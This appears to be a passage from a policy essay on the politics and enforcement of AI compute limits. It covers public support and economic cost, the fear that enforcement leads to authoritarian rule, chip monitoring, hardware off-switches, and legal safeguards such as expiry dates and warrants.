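A better survey would describe one policy and vary its cost. It might ask whether people would support a two-year halt to training more powerful models, with existing models still available, if it lowered their yearly income by a stated amount. Pollsters could give some respondents a figure of $120, the yearly loss per person implied by Acemoglu's forecast, and others $6,000, the loss implied by RAND's average. They could also tell half of each group that China had agreed to stop as well. If support was nearly as high at $6,000 as at $120, politicians would have much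 less reason to fear a backlash. The results would still call for some caution, because people often say in surveys that they would pay more than they do in practice.

Public support might depend less on the size of the economic cost than on how visible it is. Most of the output lost under a pause would be growth that never happened, and workers cannot easily notice a pay rise they would have received if a model had been trained. But construction workers would notice a cancelled project immediately, and savers would see their retirement accounts lose value. These visible losses would come in the first months, before anyone could tell whether the pause had made AI safer.

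### France's fuel tax

France had a similar problem in 2018 with a carbon tax on fuel, which the government had been raising each year. It planned to add 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel and 2.9 cents to a litre of petrol in January 2019. A driver who used 50 litres of diesel a week would have paid about €170 more a year. The tax was hardest on people in small towns and the countryside who drove long distances to work and had no good alternative. They saw the price whenever they filled the tank, and the government had recently cut taxes on wealth.

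On 17 November 2018, nearly 300,000 people, many in yellow safety vests, blocked roads and roundabouts across France to protest a planned fuel tax increase. The government suspended the increase on 4 December and dropped it the next day, even though many French people were worried about climate change. President Macron then offered tax cuts and income support worth about €10 billion, but the protests continued for months.

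A compute limit would have some of the same weaknesses. It would reduce the risk of something that may never happen, while its early costs would fall heavily on certain towns and trades. If only one country adopted it, people there could also ask why they should make sacrifices when other countries didn't, as French drivers could about cutting emissions.

But households buy fuel directly and do not buy AI chips. The French tax raised the price of something people already needed to get to work, whereas a pause on training would withhold models that nobody has used yet. The comparison fits a halt to data-centre construction better, because the price of AI services would probably rise as demand grew. It fits best with Buterin's proposal to cut nearly all existing compute, since people would lose services they rely on.

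The opponents would also be different. Investors, builders and chip companies are far fewer than French drivers, but they have more money and better access to politicians, and could fight a limit before it became law. Repealing the limit would bring relief more slowly, because a company that had abandoned a large data centre might need two years to build it, whereas France could cancel a tax increase overnight. A plain cap also raises no money to compensate anyone, unlike a compute tax or an auction of permits.

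### Does stopping get harder every year?

Some supporters of a pause want one soon because they expect it to become politically harder. In 2023, a halt would mainly have hurt venture capital investors and a few large companies. By early 2026, seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, so almost anyone with a pension in an index fund had a stake in AI. Builders, power companies and lenders now depend on it too, and local governments are coming to rely on the tax revenue. If this continues, these supporters argue, any politician who tries to stop AI will lose office.

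Public concern could also grow, which would make stopping easier. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, then barely changed, at 50% in June 2025. On this measure, concern levelled off while the industry continued to grow, which supports the people who fear delay.

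The 2026 election suggests the opposite. Data centres became an issue that candidates could win on, in the same year that the largest companies sharply raised their spending on them. The building boom helps explain how dependence on data centres and opposition to them can grow together, sometimes in the same town. Every new site employs people and pays local taxes, but neighbours can see and hear it, and customers of the same power company worry about their bills.

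How much this dependence matters also varies with the type of limit. Under a training cap, a school that uses an existing model would lose nothing immediately, and a county would still collect taxes from the data centres it already had. The people with the most to lose are those who rely on further growth, such as chipmakers, builders and shareholders who have paid for future profits. The claim that delay makes a limit politically harder is therefore more convincing for a chip quota or a halt to construction than for a training cap. It would also be less convincing if AI shares crashed before the limit began.

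The election doesn't show whether the public would keep supporting a limit that hurt the economy, because people voted before they felt any economic harm. The $2 trillion market fall came two days later. Hinojosa takes office in Texas on 19 January 2027, and if she carries out her promised pause, some Texans will be spared a data centre next door while others lose construction work. Polls of the same people before and after the pause would be the first good evidence of whether support lasts once people feel the effects.

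## Would enforcement lead to authoritarian rule?

Even a limit that voters support could leave them less free, because a government has to find and stop anyone who breaks it. Some critics think enforcement would lead step by step to authoritarian rule. Their argument has four premises:

1. A limit works only if it holds everywhere and for a long time, since one secret project could defeat it.
2. As algorithms and chips improve, smaller and smaller groups of computers become able to train a dangerous model.
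3. Governments must therefore extend their monitoring from giant data centres to small computers, and eventually to research itself.
4. Officials who gain these powers keep them and find other uses for them.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has about a 24% chance. That is unlikely, but still a high risk for something so hard to reverse.

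In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom argued that if any technology let small groups destroy civilisation, only extremely effective policing and strong global governance could prevent it. He imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, though he offered it as a thought experiment rather than a recommendation. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, applied similar reasoning to an indefinite AI pause, which he thought would probably need a worldwide authority that could slow progress in hardware and algorithms as well as restrict large training runs.

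A specialist who advised the US government on chip export controls adds that uranium, which supporters of limits often cite as a precedent, has few uses, so inspectors can track it without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many uses, and the specialist spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else, but concluded that there was probably none.

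Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", worry more about concentrated power than about policing. In a passage that a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, they argue that nonproliferation (keeping powerful AI in few hands) might help contain a superintelligence but would increase market concentration. They expect most harm to come from people misusing AI, and think the best defence is often to make powerful AI more widely available.

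### How far would enforcement have to reach?

The first two premises depend heavily on how long a limit lasts. In a study for the think tank CNAS, Scharre estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. At that rate, a $500 million training run would cost $500,000 after five years and $500 after ten. A two-year pause would end long before hobbyists could afford such a run, but they could eventually afford one under a treaty that lasted for decades. The estimate assumes that chips and algorithms keep improving at their present pace, which a strict limit would probably prevent.

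The proposals also differ in what they would monitor.

| Level | MIRI treaty | Plan A | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Tracks new chips | Foreign auditors | Factories switch to inference-only chips |
| Large data centres | Inspects every site with more than 16 H100s | Audits, published training runs, remote shut-off | Registers and phases out training chips |
| Consumer devices | Exempt unless people pool a lot of hardware | Exempt unless world production roughly doubles | Exempt |
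| Published research | Bans much of it | Requires publication, but bans new open-weight models | No ban |

The MIRI treaty restricts research partly so that governments will not have to inspect ever smaller computers. The hardwired pause avoids both intrusions, but may not last as long.

Regulating chip factories poses the least danger to liberty, because there are few of them and ordinary people never enter one. The case for the third premise is stronger for the rows further down the table.

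### Scott Alexander's comparison with medicines

Scott Alexander replied to the critics in July 2026 on Astral Codex Ten, comparing Plan A's chip rules to American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which is addictive. Drug factories and pharmacies must register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies must also prove that their stores are secure and enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips.

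The medicine rules cause a lot of irritation, lost prescriptions and occasional shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people never notice the system. Alexander expects chip rules to be easier to enforce, because chips are made in fewer factories, owned by bigger companies. He guesses the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. Since the price of computing power falls by about 30% a year, a 3% increase would cancel about one month of progress.

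Alexander also estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from around the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. This estimate is a rough blend of guesses from a chip expert, an AI model and Alexander himself, who guessed a move from the 40th percentile to the 75th.

Medicines are a good comparison for chip production, since nobody can make an advanced chip in a basement, but a less reassuring one for trade. Alexander himself notes that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids, street searches and violent cartels. Chips already have a black market, and a strict worldwide limit would make hidden chips more valuable and give police more reason to search for them. The pharmacy database is also a form of surveillance, because it shows doctors which patients take certain drugs.

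Alexander adds that people already tolerate more intrusive monitoring. Banks report suspicious payments, and OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Canada. One Astral Codex Ten reader replied that existing monitoring is also bad and doesn't justify adding more.

### What would inspectors see in a data centre?

A regulator can learn a lot about a training run without reading anyone's data. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways to monitor or control chips by how close they are to use. To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one uses, for how long and with what network capacity. Software can also recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested this software against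 developers who disguise their work.

Even 95% accuracy could expose many innocent users to investigation. Suppose a country's data centres run 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are illegal training runs, and the monitoring software correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would flag 95 illegal runs and 495 legal jobs, so about five in six flagged jobs would be legal. Inspectors might then ask a drug company or a bank to show them its code. If the law applied only to very large runs, inspectors could rule out most of the flagged jobs by size alone.

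Plan A would need more intrusive access. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, it would put most inference on computers where monitoring equipment can read the unencrypted data. The plan promises that some consumer services will keep no record of what users type, but limits the computing power that may run under that promise:

- up to 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide with a full guarantee;
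- up to 100 million with a partial, probabilistic one;
- up to 100 billion with none.

If all three categories were full, 99.9% of the computing power would have no such guarantee. In the future the plan describes, people would use AI to run companies, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read the traffic could read almost everything. The essay also points out that Plan A has elaborate measures to stop countries from leaving the deal but few to make them respect privacy.

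A participant who appears to be from the AI Futures Project argued that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives other than an indefinite halt, and that Plan A would at least spread frontier AI among more companies and countries and let the public see how developers train it. Another participant thought this missed the problem, because any government powerful enough to carry out Plan A would gain by leaving out the privacy rules, and Washington and Beijing could agree to do so.

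That objection applies more to Plan A than to a plain limit on training, because inspectors enforcing a cap in FLOP need to know the size of a training run but not what anyone asked a chatbot. Even so, Sastry and colleagues think that monitoring workloads with current techniques would probably be too intrusive for countries to accept from each other, and that even a visit to count chips might reveal other secrets.

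### Phones, laptops and home servers

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander says a government could perhaps link that many devices, but not in secret. He concludes that nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop.

If world production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, Plan A suggests that governments might limit the exemption by introducing tradable permits for these chips, which would work like a tax. Alternatively, manufacturers could redesign the chips to be useless for training AI, and people could then buy as many as they liked. At current growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s, but an AI-driven economic boom could make this happen sooner.

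The estimate of 5% to 10% would also fall as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, matching today's frontier after four years would take only about a thousandth of today's devices. That is still several million phones and computers, which would be very difficult to coordinate.

Several readers disliked the redesign more than the tax. One of them, who runs a home server built from old business hardware, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he objected to any chip that restricts what its owner may do with it. He could accept a rule only if it never covered anything that can run from an ordinary 120-volt socket. The MIRI treaty currently meets that test because its threshold is sixteen H100s, which with their servers draw about 20 kilowatts, more than ten times what such a socket supplies.

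Others doubted that regulators could separate AI chips from other chips, since graphics and AI both require many multiplications and additions. The difference in speed is smaller than Alexander's essay suggests. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that data-centre chips were about three times as fast as consumer graphics cards at training large models in 2025, and will be about five times as fast in 2035. Someone who stockpiled enough consumer cards could quickly reproduce GPT-4 but could not keep up with the most advanced models. Nvidia also sells desktop cards for AI work that are often within a factor of three of data-centre chips, and a treaty would probably have to count those as AI chips.

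A defender of compute limits argued that laws often draw arbitrary lines. American food inspectors, for example, tolerate an average of three rodent hairs per 100 grams of apple butter, but not four. A critic answered that chipmakers would profit from designing products just below any legal limit, whereas nobody profits from adding hairs. Regulators would then lower the limit, and this cycle might continue until the limit covered nearly every computer.

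US export controls support the critics' prediction that limits spread. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions that were legal to sell there. The government tightened the rule in October 2023, and the new version covered the RTX 4090, a card made for gaming. But the rule applied only to exports, so Americans could still buy the card, and it covered only the most powerful gaming hardware.

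### Research and open-weight models

The argument that enforcement would lead to authoritarian rule is strongest for restrictions on research. Stopping an idea from spreading requires controlling what people say to one another, whereas closing a data centre leaves its staff free to find other work. From the New World, which accepts a neutral cap on compute in principle, argues that arresting people for publishing papers or code would be neither legally nor politically feasible in the United States.

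There is a narrow precedent. In 1979 an American judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Nuclear secrecy has lasted better inside weapons laboratories, whose staff accept it as a condition of employment. The MIRI treaty would cover researchers in universities and private companies who have never agreed to such a condition.

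One reader imagined the American immigration agency searching for illegal data centres instead of illegal immigrants, with a bigger budget and little concern for mistakes. Another replied on Astral Codex Ten that agents could do this job without detaining or deporting anyone. That is a fair reply for data centres, but it does not cover the MIRI treaty's research ban, because enforcing that ban would mean investigating people.

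A government needs to ban AI research only if a small group could make a breakthrough without much compute. According to a comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, sudden improvements in AI design that work at a much smaller scale than frontier models seem to have been rare. The transformer took little compute to invent, but its largest benefits came only in much bigger training runs, so a cap on training could have blocked most of its benefits without a ban on the paper. That is a reason to try hardware limits before restricting research.

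Alexander concedes that Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would reduce freedom. He thinks the loss might be small, because a model that costs $10 billion to train in 2030 may be too expensive to give away. Governments are already moving toward restricting models. The United States temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and nobody can add safeguards to an open-weight model once others have copied it.

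Alexander also says that enforcing the ban would not require searching private computers, because the few companies able to train such models would stop. He may be right, but the ban would make monitoring data centres more intrusive in effect. A person who does not trust the government can now run an open-weight model at home. If new ones were illegal, the best AI available outside monitored data centres would fall further behind what is available inside them every year.

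He is less optimistic than the plan is about how governments would use it. A less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open-weight models, which concentrates power, and leave out the duty to publish research, which spreads it.

### The January 2026 chip rule

To show how little people object to chip controls, Alexander lists five requirements and says the Trump administration quietly enacted all of them in January 2026. He is referring to *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. He describes the individual requirements more or less accurately, but he doesn't mention how narrow the rule is.

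| Alexander's account | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers check their customers, as banks do | Exporters confirm that no military or weapons user will get the chips |
| Customers check their own customers | Buyers screen remote users; exporters list those linked to China, Russia and six other places |
| Customers promise not to share trained models without telling the government | Applies where a buyer or user rents out computing power; trained models may go only to users named on the licence, unless the bureau agrees |
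| Chipmakers certify customers' physical security | Exporters describe it |
| An outside laboratory tests all chips | A laboratory checks every shipment, but may test a sample |

These conditions apply only to companies that want a licence to export chips to China or Macau, and only to chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. An American company that buys chips for a data centre in Ohio does not have to meet any of them. The rule also loosened export policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused such exports before, but now reviews them case by case if the exporter meets the conditions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said the sales would strengthen American technology.

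The rule is therefore weak evidence that the United States already has much of Plan A. Plan A would regulate domestic buyers and data centres, while the Bureau of Industry and Security expected its rule to produce about 100 extra licence applications a year. Alexander's more modest point still holds, since officials can write detailed conditions for chip sales without anything like a police state.

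The text also gives his critics some support. The bureau issued it without asking for public comment, which export-control law allows, and set no expiry date. The bureau can disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and exporters that use it then lose access to the new review until they find another laboratory. That much discretion might be tolerable for a hundred export licences a year, but it would be dangerous if every large data centre in the country depended on it.

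### Who controls the off-switch?

Plan A would eventually put software on AI chips that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time. Other designs build the control into the hardware. Ansari describes one in which a chip contains 10,000 tiny security blocks, each with its own allowance of computation. When its allowance runs out, a block stops part of the chip until a new licence arrives. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* lists other possible controls, including making chips work only in approved places or connect only to approved chips.

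The "governor", Aguirre's term for whoever controls these features, could use them to stop an illegal training run or to shut down a newspaper's computers a week before an election. A licence that expires by default is especially open to abuse, because an official can punish someone by not renewing it and then blame a backlog. A reader on Astral Codex Ten raised a less dramatic but perhaps more likely danger, that officials would keep compute artificially scarce and profit from deciding who gets it.

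Sharing the switch can reduce this risk, depending on how the parties share it. Suppose two governments act independently, and each has a 5% chance of abusing the switch in a given year and a 90% chance of using it when there is a real breach.

| Who can stop the chips | Chance of abuse in a year | Chance of stopping a real breach |
|---|---|---|
| Either government alone | 9.8% | 99% |
| Only both together | 0.25% | 81% |

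Plan A uses the first arrangement, because a government that is cheating would never agree to switch off its own chips. That makes the limit harder to break but gives two governments the power to damage an economy. One participant in the debate suggested that China might trigger a shutdown if its economy depended less on AI than America's did. Few American politicians would agree to keep the country's armed forces away from its own data centres, but Forethought thinks a credible threat might require this, so that the forces could not protect a project that broke the rules.

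### The danger of having no limit

Defenders of Plan A argue that the present course is also likely to concentrate power. If one company wins the race to superintelligence, Alexander writes, it could collect most of the income that now goes to workers. Its government might then merge with it or seize it, or the company might overthrow the government. Plan A is meant to prevent this by holding everyone to the same rising limit. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

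This prediction assumes that governments follow the plan. A reader on Astral Codex Ten complained that the scenario assumes the United States makes only good decisions. Such a scenario can describe a path that avoids dictatorship, but it doesn't show how likely a real government is to stay on that path.

AI also makes repression cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) explains that governments spied on their citizens long before AI, but needed much more money and labour to do it on a large scale. It adds that democracies also build surveillance systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a cycle in which governments pay for better surveillance, companies improve their technology to win the contracts, and the improvements make further control possible. Facial recognition companies with such contracts increased their total software production by 48.6%.

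A compute limit would do little to stop that cycle, because existing models can recognise faces and read messages. A pause on training might even leave more chips free for such work. A limit has a better chance of preventing the concentration of power that Alexander fears, since that requires AI much more capable than today's.

In the worst outcome, a government could restrict private companies, exempt its own military and intelligence agencies, and end up with both the most powerful AI and the power to switch off everyone else's. An exemption for national security is therefore a better warning sign of authoritarian rule than the amount of paperwork required to buy chips. The MIRI treaty and Plan A may be safer in this respect than a purely domestic law, because each superpower would have a strong interest in checking that the other's government had no secret project, though neither would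 have much reason to protect the other's citizens.

### Which safeguards exist?

Most suggested safeguards have precedents in other areas of law, but few exist in a form that could protect the public under a strict compute limit.

| Safeguard | Already in use | For a compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Surveillance and emergency powers | About ten years in the hardwired pause; none in the MIRI treaty |
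| Court warrant | Many American workplace inspections | Would depend on each country's law |
| Minimum hardware size | Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | 16 H100s in the MIRI treaty |
| Privacy-preserving verification | Billing and power records | Meters on chips and mathematical proofs, still in development |
| Shared control | International nuclear inspections | Mutual audits and shut-off in Plan A |

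Expiry dates on government powers are easy to extend. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave investigators wider access to business records and set the power to expire at the end of 2005. It then extended the power repeatedly, and the government used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The power lapsed in 2020. The January chip rule rests partly on national emergencies that presidents declared in 1994 and 2001. Each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and every president since has renewed both.

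These cases support the fourth premise, but not every power lasts. Biden's reporting rules for large training runs lasted only 15 months. An industry with money and access to the president can sometimes get rid of a rule it dislikes. Ordinary people whose messages a government reads in secret have much less chance of stopping it. An expiry date would work better if extending the power required a new law, passed by recorded vote, and if inspectors had to delete their records when the power ended.

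Warrants have a similar weakness. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant when an owner refuses to let them in, but it allowed exceptions for closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing. A court might put AI data centres in that category. Secrecy can also undermine judicial control. A special court approved the collection of phone records, but the public learned of it only through a leak in 2013. A warrant for the contents of a data centre would protect people better if the judge had to hear from someone opposing the search.

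Exempting hardware below a minimum size is the most direct protection for ordinary users. Biden's order set its reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The MIRI treaty's limit is 16 H100s, about 6,000 times lower. That limit exempts almost everyone now, but if the price of computing power fell by 30% a year, the cost of reaching it would fall from $500,000 to about $14,000 in ten years and $2,400 in 15. If the treaty lasted that long, its members would have to raise the limit or start inspecting people's homes. Raising the limit would also let small groups train more capable models, which is the critics' second premise.

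Better verification technology could make some of the intrusion unnecessary. H100s already have operation counters, but Ansari considers them too easy to tamper with. Developing secure meters would take 18 months to four years, and putting them into enough chips would take another four years. Even if that work began on the first day of a ten-year pause, the meters would not be widespread until more than halfway through it. Until then, governments would have to rely on inspectors in the buildings. Ansari thinks the meters can be breakable as long as inspectors can see that someone has tampered with them, which is roughly how international nuclear inspectors use seals.

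The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also recommends legal protection for employees who report what AI companies are doing. A compute limit would need the same protection for the regulator's staff, who would probably be the first to know if an official used the off-switch against a political opponent.
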